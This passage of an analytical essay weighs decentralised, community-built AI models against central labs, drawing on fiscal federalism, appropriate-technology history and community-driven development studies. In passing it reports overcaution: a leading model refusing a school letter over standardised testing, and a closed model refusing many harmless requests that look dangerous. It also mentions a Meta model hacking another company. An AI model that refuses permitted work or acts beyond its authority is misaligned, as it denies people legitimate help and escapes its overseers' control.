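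Varshney (2023) makes an earlier, academic version of the argument in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, comparing the provider of a closed model to a colonial power that treats its own moral philosophy as universally correct. Users of a closed model have to accept its provider's ideas of right and wrong. Varshney, who works at IBM, argues that open models let communities set their own standards, and gives the example of a health organisation in East Africa that retrained Meta's Llama 2 in Kiswahili.

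### Many builders, or many users of one builder

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, starts from a similar premise in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. "Humanity is not a monoculture," he writes, so any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. He proposes giving everyone a personal agent aligned with that person's goals rather than Meta's. He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

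Zuckerberg expects safety to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but he argues that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

This is mostly an argument for many users rather than many builders. Meta would still train the models and set the "legal and safety boundaries". Zuckerberg does want several leading labs whose models have different values, and he says Meta will release some open models again. But TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* points out that he never calls for "democratizing" AI, perhaps because that would mean letting everyone develop the technology as well as use it. Tech Policy Press' *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals* objects that a handful of companies would still control the infrastructure that billions of personal agents depend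 on. Someone with a Meta agent could tell it what to do, which gives them some power to change the system, but they could not overrule Meta on what the agent refuses to do.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more worried about concentrated power than about matching preferences. In *All Watched Over*, on the Windows on Theory blog, he recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers to replace IBM's mainframes, and whose movement led to the Apple II. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because more capable systems need more computing, data and power, which few organisations can afford. Barak thinks that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including an AI system itself. He argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, not the virtue of its presidents. A world with many builders could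 avoid such a monopoly and still have models with much the same defaults.

All three have commercial ties to the question. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for retraining models on a customer's own data, so it earns money when organisations want models of their own. It says that it benefits when customers use what sets them apart. Barak's employer, OpenAI, sells closed models, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* notes, so his argument partly conflicts with its business interests. He wrote the post after a discussion with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but says the views are his own.

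Meta plans to give billions of people free agents and to auction extra computing to those who want to pay for it. That auction weakens the lawyer example, since the richer side in a lawsuit could buy more computing for its AI lawyer. Meta also makes most of its money from advertising. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the essay leaves this out. Advertisers would presumably pay well to reach people through an agent that knows everything they care about, although Zuckerberg promises a private mode that Meta cannot see into.

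### When local control is worth the cost

Economists have long studied a similar choice in government, between providing a service locally and providing it nationally. The standard starting point is a theorem that Wallace Oates published in 1972. The theorem, as summarised in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016), is that local provision is at least as good as central provision if there are no spillovers (effects on people outside the area) and no economies of scale (where one large supplier costs less than several small ones).

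Usually at least one of these is present, which creates a trade-off. A central government tends to provide the same services everywhere, while a local one tends to ignore its neighbours. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* recommends assigning each service to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs.

Applied to AI, the rule can be worked through with invented numbers. Three communities of equal size each want a model to give medical advice, but disagree about how direct it should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 8. The loss to each community is the squared distance between what it wants and what it gets, so a large mismatch hurts much more than a small one. A single model set at 5 costs

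(5 − 2)² + (5 − 5)² + (5 − 8)² = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18

No single setting brings the total loss below 18. Three local models, set at 2, 5 and 8, fit perfectly but require two more rounds of training. If each extra round costs c, in the same units as the loss, the local models are better overall when 2c is less than 18, or c is less than 9.

Above that price, a single model saves more than it loses in fit. At a price of 12, it saves 24 and loses 18 in fit. *Local Decentralization and Optimal Government* argues more generally that the savings from having a few large units could compensate the people who would have preferred small ones. Here, compensating the two outer communities would take 9 each and leave 6 of the savings. But unless someone pays them, those two communities bear the whole loss while everyone shares the savings.

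The result changes if the people able to build in each community are unlike their neighbours. Suppose that in all three places these people want 6. The three local models then cost

(6 − 2)² + (6 − 5)² + (6 − 8)² = 16 + 1 + 4 = 21

which is worse than the single model even before anyone pays for training. There are three builders but only one set of preferences among them.

Less extreme cases have milder results. The table includes one where builders settle halfway between their community's wish and their own preference for 6, and another where local models start from an upstream model set at 5 and are adapted only halfway to what the community wants.

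| Arrangement | Settings | Loss in fit | Beats the single model at 5 if each extra bill is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, set in the middle | 5 | 18 | – |
| One model, set to its owner's taste | 8 | 45 | never |
| Three models that match their communities | 2, 5, 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Three models, adapted halfway from an upstream model | 3.5, 5, 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Three models, builders halfway to their own preference | 4, 5.5, 7 | 5.25 | about 6.4 |
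| Three models, builders who all want 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 21 | never |

The loss of 18 assumes a central builder that aims for the middle, so the row for an owner's taste also matters. If the realistic alternative is a company that sets its only model at 8, even three unrepresentative local models are better, as long as each extra model costs less than 12.

Spillovers weaken the case for local models. Suppose people also come across other communities' models, through messages or articles those models write, and mind a mismatch there a fraction s as much as in their own. The total loss from mismatch is then 108s with the three matching local models and 18 + 36s with the single model. Once s reaches a quarter, the local models have no advantage even if training is free. Spillovers don't always have this effect. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) shows that in some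 conditions stronger spillovers narrow the gap between central and local provision instead of widening it.

Both the theorem and the example assume that a central supplier gives everybody the same thing, but a software company doesn't have to. If a prompt could set one model to 2, 5 or 8, that model would fit every community for the cost of a single training run and beat every other arrangement in the table. The economic case for separate builders therefore depends on Thinking Machines' technical claim that prompts don't change a model's deeper habits. Where prompts are good enough, the remaining argument for separate builders is the danger of capture.

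### Knowing what people want does not settle their conflicts

Hayek's argument applies less well to values than to knowledge. The shipper and the estate agent know different facts, which can all be true and useful to others, but two people's values can conflict. A builder can't decide which values should take priority just by understanding both people's more accurately.

Hayek also thought decentralisation solved only part of the problem, because people still need to fit their plans to everyone else's, which prices help them do in an economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it, without needing to know what happened or where. A community training its own model gets no such signal when the model harms people elsewhere.

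*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In its example, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system succeeds, and the developer leaves it running even after learning that it also increases political polarisation. The system is fully aligned with the developer's goals but harms society.

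Making every model loyal to its owner, as Zuckerberg proposes, improves direct alignment but may do nothing for social alignment. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* asks what such an agent should do for someone who values harassment or wants help oppressing a community. Zuckerberg answers that people with competing interests will check one another. That is plausible when two companies with good lawyers dispute a contract, but less so when the victim doesn't know an agent is working against them, or when the harm is spread over millions of people who each lose too little to respond.

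A central builder can't simply add up everyone's wishes either. Suppose three people rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining rankings avoids all problems of this kind, short of letting one person dictate the result. They conclude that society can give AI systems only a partial ranking, which covers the choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives, and leaves the rest open.

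They also expect smaller groups to agree on more than larger ones do. That supports a division of labour much like Oates's, in which larger groups set a few rules about harm to outsiders and communities decide the rest for themselves. Korinek and Balwit would apply some of those rules directly to the AI systems as well as to their operators, because an operator may not follow them.

Decentralised builders help minorities that live, worship or work together, but do little for people who are outnumbered everywhere. In the earlier example, standard training turned a 60–40 split into roughly 98–2. If the 40% who want answer B are spread evenly over three communities of equal size, B is a minority view in each, and three local models will repeat that result. If B's support is instead 90% in one community, 20% in another and 10% in the third, it is still 40% overall, but each model usually gives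 its own community's majority answer, and about 87% of people get the answer they prefer instead of 60%.

### The power to retrain is also the power to misuse

Anyone who can retrain a model to respect a community's customs can also retrain it to help with fraud or weapons. Thinking Machines concedes this, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 remark that useful and harmful technologies are so close that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Axios points out that a company can no longer monitor, restrict or recall open weights once it has released them.

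The company's answer is research into making models safer without taking away ownership. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* reports that the company's first open-weights model scored 78% on refusing harmful requests in FORTRESS, a test about weapons and violence. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, scored 36%, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96%. But Fable 5 scored only 55% on harmless requests that look dangerous, while Inkling scored 96%. These figures describe Inkling as released. Thinking Machines says it is still studying how retraining by customers affects safety, which is the more important question for decentralised alignment.

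Zuckerberg expects defenders to stay ahead of attackers because they will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He proposes that labs give governments unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems early. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

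Zuckerberg's case is stronger for software than for biology. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can often repair it everywhere within days, whereas a vaccine has to be made, tested and then given to each person. He admits there are few precedents for judging the biological risk, and would control dangerous materials more tightly than knowledge. He would also change his approach if harmful examples began to appear, but that could be too late if the first one were a pandemic.

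Barak, who works on AI safety, argues against the idea that safety requires central control by pointing to past cases where governments used real threats to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and terrorists when the US National Security Agency was expanding its surveillance, but he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. These examples are a good reason to distrust emergency powers, but they don't show that every danger is of that size, and Barak himself wants builders to train guardrails into models.

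In practice, all three advocates keep some decisions central. Zuckerberg sets legal and safety boundaries, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling to follow an internal specification of safe behaviour before releasing it to anyone else. According to Belshaw in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the writer Alex Chalmers defends this kind of arrangement, arguing that decentralisation works only within a framework that coordinates local actors, limits what they can do and steps in when things go wrong. Whoever runs that framework then also becomes a target for people seeking control. China has many AI companies, but they are all subject to the same rules, so having many companies gives users little protection on subjects the state cares about.

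### Who can build, and at what price

The argument for many builders therefore depends on local builders resembling the communities they build for. Hayek could take this for granted because the shipper in his example acts on his own knowledge and bears the result. But somebody who trains a model for a town or a language group acts for thousands of others. Doing so takes technical skill, spare time and money or a backer, and people who have all of these may have more in common with engineers elsewhere than with their own neighbours. Aid projects that give villages control of money face the same risk, because better-connected residents can take over. Checking for this risk means comparing the builders' preferences with those of the whole community, including people who never attend meetings.

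Communities also have to be able to afford to adapt a model, and adapting a small one has become cheap. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a demonstration in which Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small retrained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen by itself, in just over four hours and for $426. Retraining cut the Qwen model's prediction errors on new data by about 15%.

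But the $426 did not cover finding out what a community wants. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to close one gap between reward models. At an assumed 25 cents each, that many comparisons would cost about $25,000, roughly sixty times as much as the demonstration. A community would also have to repeat at least some of the work whenever it moved to a newer upstream model.

Training a model from scratch to avoid inheriting another builder's values is far more expensive. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and still began post-training with material generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Thinking Machines describes this as a small part of the training. Still, a well-funded builder devoted to independent models found it worthwhile to use other models' output, and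 a builder with less money would have to use more of it.

Tinker's customers give an idea of who can pay. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the first customers as AI researchers and later ones as businesses with models for financial judgement, hardware design and specialised coding. The company also gives grants for research and teaching. An outside funder could likewise pay for a community with no budget, but the model might then serve the funder's preferences as well as the community's.

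## Did appropriate technology serve poor users better?

Outside funders paid for technology on behalf of poor communities long before language models existed. From the late 1960s, engineers and aid workers promoted appropriate technology, or cheap, small technology that its users can maintain. Like today's advocates of decentralised AI, they thought that technology built by large organisations in rich countries would not suit everyone else. Their record now covers half a century and includes both successes and failures.

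### Schumacher's case for smaller tools

The movement grew out of the ideas of E. F. Schumacher, a German-born economist who worked for Britain's National Coal Board from 1950 to 1970. According to Leonard (2022), in *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*, Schumacher said he led a "double-life" there, helping to mechanise British mines while privately coming to believe that heavy machinery was wrong for poor countries. In 1955 he spent three months in Burma assessing a development plan by American consultants for the United Nations. The plan called for dams, roads and industrial farming, and he thought it would erode the country's Buddhist culture.

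Varma's *E. F. Schumacher* summarises the economic argument of Schumacher's best-known book, *Small Is Beautiful* (1973). Rich countries have plenty of capital and few spare workers, so their engineers design machines that save labour. Poor countries have many workers and little capital. A modern factory in a poor country therefore employs few people. It also ruins village producers, who then move to cities that have no work for them.

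Schumacher compared technologies by the cost of equipping one worker. He called traditional tools £1 technology and modern Western equipment £1,000 technology, and he wanted something in between, at about £100. With £1 million, a government could equip 1,000 workers at £1,000 each or 10,000 at £100 each. Traditional tools could equip a million, but Schumacher thought they produced too little to lift anyone out of poverty. He therefore wanted workplaces that were cheap and close to where poor people live, with simple methods and local materials.

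He also wanted work to remain satisfying, and borrowed a distinction between tools and machines. A carpet loom is a tool because it holds the threads while the weaver's fingers make the carpet, whereas a power loom is a machine because it takes over the human part of the work.

In 1966 Schumacher and some colleagues founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group, now the charity Practical Action. Real Life's *Appropriate Measures* describes one of its early successes, in Zambia, where egg producers wanted cartons made from waste paper. The smallest machine on the market had to make a million cartons a month to be economical, but Zambia needed only a million a year. The group designed a smaller machine at a reasonable price. Manufacturers had designed the existing machines for markets at least twelve times as large, without setting out to exclude Zambian egg producers.

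Schumacher argued that technology made for rich markets serves rich users' needs, and he proposed small tools as a remedy. His diagnosis could be right even if small tools from well-meaning outsiders turned out to be a poor remedy.

### Does technology follow the needs of the people who make it?

Farming is a good test of the diagnosis because a crop variety that resists one region's insects may do nothing against another's. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, combined data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output with records of where the world's crop pests and diseases occur. They found that research concentrates on conditions in the countries that lead it. The more a country's pests differed from those in the leading countries, the less new technology it took up and the less its farms produced.

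Using an economic model, Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. If one country's farms produced five tonnes per hectare more than another's, the mismatch would account for very roughly 0.75 to 1 tonne of that. This is a large effect for a single cause, but other causes account for at least four-fifths of the gap.

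Plant breeders can produce this result without any ill will towards poor farmers, by working on pests that harm farmers who can pay. Drug companies neglect some diseases of the poor for a similar reason. A public scientist who wants to help poor farmers may still not know which seeds they want. In *New seeds, better seeds?*, Puerto imagines such a scientist choosing between the most productive variety, the most nutritious one and the one best suited to a changing climate.

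If a builder's circumstances matter this much, poor countries should gain when a country more like them becomes a centre of innovation. In *Appropriate Entrepreneurship?*, Lerner, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the growth of venture capital in China. They found that as Chinese investment in a sector grew, entrepreneurship in other emerging markets rose substantially, mainly where conditions resembled China's. Local investors drove the effect, and the new firms looked more like existing Chinese companies. The Chinese companies were presumably building for Chinese customers, so other countries benefited because their circumstances happened to be similar.

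Medical patents test more directly whether the builder's identity matters, because male and female inventors work in the same country and often on the same diseases. Koning's *Too Few Women Get to Invent* describes a study he did with Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson, *Who do we invent for?* (Science, 2021). They took 441,504 American medical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and ran each one's title, abstract and opening through National Library of Medicine software that labels a text's subject and whether it concerns men or women. An earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), explains that they inferred an inventor's sex from the first name, and only when at least 95% of people with that name were of one sex.

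All-female inventor teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented* adds that the pattern held within narrow areas of invention, so it isn't only because more women work in gynaecology. But women appeared on a quarter of the patents, according to McGill University's *Patently harmful* (2021). Koning and colleagues calculate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%.

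Those two figures imply there were about 54,000 such patents, and that equal representation would have raised their share of all medical patents from about 12% to about 14%. The inventor's sex therefore had a modest effect on the direction of research.

Who led the teams also mattered. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020), in *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, compared research areas over time. When the share of female inventors in an area was 10 percentage points higher, the share of patents focused on women was 1.2 points higher, but only where women led the teams. Areas with more women in supporting roles produced no more of these patents. By analogy, an AI company's models probably won't change much if it hires a varied staff but leaves the same people in charge.

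Funders may have contributed to this too. In 2010, mostly female teams produced nearly 33% of published scientific discoveries but only 16.2% of patents. Koning attributes the gap to many causes, including biased feedback when women try to commercialise ideas aimed at women.

These studies are observational, and scientists who already care about women's health may seek out teams that work on it. A patent also may not lead to a treatment that anyone receives. But the farming and patent studies support similar conclusions using quite different methods, and Schumacher's diagnosis looks broadly right. His remedy is harder to judge because it requires people to build for users whose circumstances they don't share.

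### Two handpumps that lasted

The India Mark II, probably the most widespread handpump in the world, followed an expensive failure. When drought hit the Indian states of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh in 1967, UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, imported drilling rigs to give villages new wells quickly. According to *How Three Handpumps Revolutionised Rural Water Supplies* (Baumann and Furey, 2013), crews fitted the wells with traditional cast-iron pumps designed to give one family a few hundred litres a day, but whole villages used them for more than ten hours a day. In 1974 a UNICEF survey found that about 75% of these pumps were out of action, and UNICEF considered ending its support for drilling.

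By then, charities in Jalna and Sholapur, in western India, had begun making stronger pumps out of steel. RWSN's *How three handpumps revolutionised Rural Water Supplies* (2013) credits the design behind the India Mark II to an anonymous engineer in Sholapur. But the charities did little to coordinate. Their pumps all differed, and even parts for the same design were not interchangeable, which made repairs difficult. The charities knew the wells better than UNICEF's suppliers had, but their pumps could not spread without a shared standard.

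UNICEF worked with a government engineering institute and Richardson & Cruddas, a state manufacturer, and coordinated their effort to turn the Sholapur pump into one that any simply equipped workshop could make. They wanted it to cost less than $200, run for a year without failing, use materials available in India and take less effort from the women who pumped the water. The partners never signed a contract, but they all understood that anyone would be free to copy the design. After field tests in 1976 and 1977, UNICEF recruited private manufacturers. By 1984 there were 36, and competition had lowered the price considerably.

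For 15 years UNICEF paid independent inspectors to check India Mark II pumps before delivery, so that parts from different factories would be interchangeable. India's standards body published a specification for the pump in 1980 and revised it three times in the next ten years. By 2010 about four million of these pumps were supplying water across India.

Villagers had little part in maintaining the pumps. Engineering for Change notes that replacing even the parts above ground takes a trained mechanic with special tools, and state water boards had to send out mobile repair teams. Between 1983 and 1988 engineers tested a modified pump, the India Mark III, that was much easier to take apart and took 67% less time to repair. But it cost about a third more and worked only to a depth of 30 metres. Maintenance costs didn't fall, because spare parts still came through the old government channels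 and the states kept as many repair teams as before.

Baumann and Furey conclude that ease of repair was not decisive, since villagers who could keep their diesel irrigation pumps running could have repaired either handpump. To do so, they needed a reliable supply of parts and regular outside support, which a redesigned pump could not provide.

Villagers do more of the work on Zimbabwe's Bush Pump, a version of which has been in service since 1933. Its most important part is a hardwood block that acts as both bearing and lever. In *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, Morgan (1989) says the block usually lasts two decades and keeps working when badly worn. Peter Morgan developed the modern version, so he has an interest in the matter, but he never patented it. Morgan (2009), in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, says the government made it the national standard in 1989 after heavy-duty trials.

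The villagers who will use a Bush Pump choose its site with help from local water diviners, drill the hole and maintain the pump. Mol and de Laet, in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump. Mechanics of a Fluid Technology*, attribute its success to "fluidity", meaning that the pump, its uses and even its maker's role can change without the technology failing. Users can improvise repairs, and when a village won't cooperate, a few families can take responsibility for the pump instead.

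Redfield (2016), in *Fluid technologies*, admires this account but doubts how widely it applies. The account assumes a state that is successfully building a nation, and Zimbabwe's later troubles drove many of its citizens abroad. Redfield contrasts the pump with the LifeStraw, a Danish company's trademarked filter that lets one person at a time drink dirty water. The original LifeStraw has no moving parts and needs no village committee or working government, but it also gives its users nothing to adapt and no shared supply.

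Neither pump was purely the work of its users. Morgan was a microbiologist who came from abroad, and UNICEF is an international agency.

### A stove, a roundabout and a laptop

Smoke from indoor cooking fires harms the lungs of people who can't afford cleaner fuel, and many charities and governments have promoted improved stoves. In *Up in Smoke* (2016), Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone tested one in a randomised trial with a charity in the Indian state of Orissa. Laboratory tests had shown that the stove gave off less smoke indoors and needed less fuel. A lottery decided which households received it first, and the researchers followed them for up to four years.

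People with the new stoves breathed in less smoke in the first year, but the effect then disappeared. The researchers found no improvement in health and no saving in fuel. Households used the stoves irregularly, didn't maintain them properly and gradually went back to their old ones. The stove met most of Schumacher's criteria, since it was cheap and simple and households supplied the mud and labour themselves, but people didn't value it enough to keep using and maintaining it.

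The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that pumped water into a raised tank as it turned. Advertising on the tank was supposed to pay for maintenance. In 2006 the US government and private foundations announced $16.4 million for the project, which aimed to install 4,000 PlayPumps in southern Africa. Each cost about $14,000, several times as much as an ordinary handpump, and was meant to serve 2,500 people. The Guardian calculated in 2009 that children would have to play on the roundabout for nearly 27 hours a day to supply that many people with a minimum of 15 litres each, since it could pump only about 1,400 litres an hour.

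When the children weren't playing, women had to push the PlayPump's roundabout themselves, which many found tiring or embarrassing. Villagers generally couldn't repair it and had to wait for the supplier's technicians. Few companies wanted to advertise in remote villages, so there wasn't enough money for maintenance either. The donors who chose the PlayPump did like it.

One Laptop per Child, a non-profit organisation that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. Peru's government bought hundreds of thousands of them. *Technology and Child Development* compared more than 300 rural primary schools, some of them randomly chosen to receive the laptops. The number of computers per student rose from 0.12 to 1.18, but after 15 months the study found no effect on mathematics or language scores. It found some inconclusive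 evidence of better general reasoning.

*Laptops in the Long Run*, a ten-year follow-up by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, covered 531 schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance or on how many students finished school or went to university. Students became better at using computers, but teachers hardly used the laptops in class.

This case suggests that openness alone is not enough to serve poor users well. The laptop ran open-source software, and its designers wanted children to open it up and rewrite its programs. But few teachers had the training to help them, and a ministry in Lima, rather than the schools themselves, had decided that the schools needed laptops.

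### Did the movement ignore power?

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that members of the appropriate technology movement expected good tools to change society by themselves, and seldom asked which institutions decided what technology got built or why earlier alternatives had lost. Varma makes a similar criticism of Schumacher, who wanted the West to send poor countries small technology instead of large. Western companies would still have owned the designs, and Varma sees no reason they would have licensed small machines more generously than large ones.

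Renewable energy partly supports this. Schumacher's followers saw wind and solar power as small and decentralised. The cost of wind power fell from $2,600 per kilowatt in 1981 to $800 in 1998, but the technology succeeded without taking power away from anybody. Varma observes that large companies had by then taken over much of the business.

Schumacher's partial answer was that changing who owned the factories was not enough, because socialist countries had done that and, he thought, were still using up resources and degrading work much as capitalist ones did. His defenders can give a better reply by pointing to the handpumps. Nobody held a patent on either pump, so no foreign company could control its supply, and in India government purchasing and public inspection kept the quality up. This arrangement was political, even if the engineers who made it didn't describe it that way. It also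 needed a large state and a UN agency, which fits poorly with "small is beautiful."

Others thought the movement had too little to do with markets. Real Life quotes a former supporter who blamed its decline on "well-intentioned tinkerers" who had not designed for the market. Varma adds that many poor people never wanted small technology. Indian farmers were trying hard to get modern machinery and fertiliser, and people were generally glad of electricity and hospitals. Varma considered it ethnocentric for outsiders to tell them they shouldn't want such things. The movement was founded to serve poor people's needs but did not always find out what they preferred, so it sometimes fell short by the standard of representation.

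### Who could reject, repair or change it

All of these builders meant well, so good intentions can't explain why some of their projects worked and others failed. UNICEF wanted to help Indian villagers as much in 1967 as in 1977, but most of its first pumps broke. The table compares the cases.

| Technology | Main designers | Who paid | Who repaired it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India Mark II | Indian engineers, with UNICEF | UNICEF and Indian governments | Mostly government teams | Millions in use |
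| Bush Pump | Engineers and a scientist in Zimbabwe | Government and aid agencies | Villagers | National standard |
| Improved stove, Orissa | Outside designers | A charity, with small household contributions | Households, which mostly didn't | Use declined |
| PlayPump | South African inventors | Foreign donors | The supplier's technicians | Far below its target |
| Laptop, Peru | American engineers | Peru's government | Schools, with little support | No academic gain |

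Users can always reject a technology by not using it. The households in Orissa did that, but the charity had already paid, so the builders lost nothing by it. When UNICEF counted broken pumps in India, it found enough to threaten the whole programme, so villagers' experience then had consequences for the people paying.

Repair depended less on a device's design than on whether parts and mechanics were available. That is why the Mark III disappointed while irrigation pumps in the same villages kept running. The ability to change the design also mattered. Charities in Sholapur could replace the top of a failing pump, and dozens of companies could later build the improved version without asking permission. In most of these examples, though, engineers and officials who dealt with villages had that ability, rather than the villagers.

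Five well-known cases can't prove that such control makes the difference. The handpumps might have done better than the stoves simply because everybody needs water and can tell at once whether a pump works, whereas the benefits of a cleaner stove build up slowly and are hard to see. UNICEF's two attempts are the best evidence against this explanation, because the need for water was the same both times.

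*Schumacher In The Age Of Generative AI* (Berry and Stockman, 2024) applies Schumacher's theory of technology to generative AI. A community that receives a free model with open weights has permission to change it, as Peruvian children had with their laptops. Judging by the handpumps, it would still need somebody nearby who could retrain the model when it gave bad answers, and a funder who would notice if people stopped using it.

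## Does control over the money let communities get what they want?

A ministry chose the laptops in Peru, and a charity chose the stoves in Orissa. Community-driven development instead gives the choice, and the money to carry it out, to the villages or neighbourhoods that have to live with the result. An outside funder still pays and sets the rules. *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013) puts the World Bank's spending on local participation of all kinds at almost $85 billion over a decade. It distinguishes "organic" participation, which citizens organise themselves, from "induced" participation, which governments and donors try to create through projects like these.

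This record is more useful than the history of pumps and stoves for judging whom a project serves, because researchers in some studies asked people what they wanted and then checked what they got.

### How a village spends a grant

The GoBifo project began in Sierra Leone soon after the civil war, with World Bank support. *Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018) reports that each village received $4,677, whatever its size. A village committee managed the money, and a facilitator spent a total of about six months with the villagers over three and a half years.

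*Community-driven development* (White, Menon and Waddington, 2018) describes how facilitators divided each village into women, young people and men, and asked each group for its own development plan. Women and young people might not have said what they wanted in a general meeting. Women also had to sit on the committee and co-sign for its bank account.

The villages then chose their projects, spending 43% of the money on small works such as latrines, 26% on farming investments such as grain stores, and 17% on skills training and starting small businesses. Funders of such programmes typically ask villagers to contribute about a tenth of the cost, and they release the grant in instalments. The economic case for letting villages choose is Oates's rule, since villagers know their own needs and a latrine hardly affects anyone in the next village.

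Helping people decide how to use the money was expensive. For every dollar of grants, GoBifo spent 63 cents on training and facilitation, or about a dollar if management and monitoring are included. Grants made up 47% of the budget, so communities controlled less than half of the money even in a project designed to give them control. Other programmes offered much less help. The first phase of Tuungane, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, gave villages roughly $1 per person per year and four days of technical training.

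### Better facilities, same decision-makers

Casey, who helped to run the GoBifo trial, reviewed research on seven programmes, most of it from randomised trials. Four of the trials had results similar enough to combine. Casey gave more weight to the more precise ones:

combined effect = Σ(effect ÷ SE²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SE²)

SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in each result. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much villages or households ordinarily differ, so that wells and latrines can be compared on the same scale. The last column of the table shows what happened when researchers later gave communities something new to decide or share.

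| Country | Local facilities | Economic welfare | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 0.123 | 0.015 | Mixed |
| DR Congo | 0.013 | −0.090 | No change |
| Liberia | −0.027 | 0.089 | Somewhat more cooperation |
| Sierra Leone | 0.204 | 0.376 | No change |
| Sudan | – | – | No change |
| Combined | 0.120 | 0.055 | – |

An improvement of 0.12 standard deviations would move a village from the 50th to about the 55th percentile for its facilities. That is modest, but the grants were small and several of these countries were at war or had just stopped fighting. Afghanistan carries two-thirds of the weight in the combined figure for economic welfare because its result, which was close to zero, was so precise. Sierra Leone did far better, perhaps because its villages spent so much of the money on things that could earn an income.

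GoBifo hardly changed how villages made decisions. After it ended, researchers offered each village in the trial a gift of either salt or batteries and quietly watched how people chose between them. In villages that had not taken part in GoBifo, men spoke twice as often as women, and only two of the 20 or so women at a typical meeting spoke at all. Villages that had taken part for years were no different. On an index of 33 measures of how open the discussion was, the estimated effect was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.04, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed more than a small effect.

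When researchers gave villages in Congo $1,000 with few conditions attached, they found that the Tuungane program had made no difference to who took charge or how villages chose a project. The best result came from Liberia, where people in participating villages put 7.5% more into a shared fund, but the gain appeared only in groups that included men.

Casey suggests that villagers followed the funder's rules while the money depended on it and then had no reason to continue. The programmes may also have been trying to build trust that villages had from the start. In Sierra Leone, 95% of people would already trust another community member with a financial transaction. Women did lack influence, but practice at running a latrine project didn't give them more of it.

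### From hearing about a project to speaking at the meeting

White and colleagues examined 25 evaluations of 23 programmes in 21 countries and reached similar conclusions. They also collected participation figures, which were available for nine programmes. On average, 73% of households had a member who had heard of the programme, 57% had one who knew about the meetings where the community was supposed to express its wishes, 41% had one who attended, and only 16% had one who spoke.

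In the seven programmes with data, women were half as likely as men to have heard of the programme. The gap was wider for attending a meeting and widest for speaking at one. Men outnumbered women on project committees by nearly three to one.

At some meetings in Malawi and Zambia, people had little to decide. Leaders told them how much sand and how many bricks to bring, and fined those who contributed nothing. White and colleagues wrote that "people participated in making bricks, not decisions." In other cases, the funder's own procedures limited who applied and for what. Zambia's social fund advertised itself at the annual conference of headmasters, which helps explain why so much of its money went to school repairs. In Afghanistan, villagers who couldn't read couldn't fill in the forms.

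Rules can increase women's participation in community decisions. By the end of a long-running programme in the Philippines, women made up 55% of participants in village assemblies. A rule requiring equal numbers of men and women on Congolese committees raised women's share from 31% to 47%, but it did not change the types of project that villages chose.

The silent majority may still have got what they wanted. A woman may say nothing because her neighbour has already asked for the well she wants, and a farmer may skip a long meeting to avoid losing a morning's work. To find out whether silence matters, researchers have to compare the result with what people wanted.

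### Whose preferences won?

In the Philippines, villages in the KALAHI-CIDSS programme drew up proposals and then competed for funding within their municipality. Labonne and Chase (2009), in *Who Is at the Wheel When Communities Drive Development?*, studied 1,200 households in 66 communities. Community members disagreed about what they needed most, with roads, water, health, electricity and help with livelihoods each the top priority of at least 10%. Casey reports that the villages' proposals, and the projects that won funding, reflected what households had said they wanted. They matched the wishes of richer and better-educated households no more closely than those of others.

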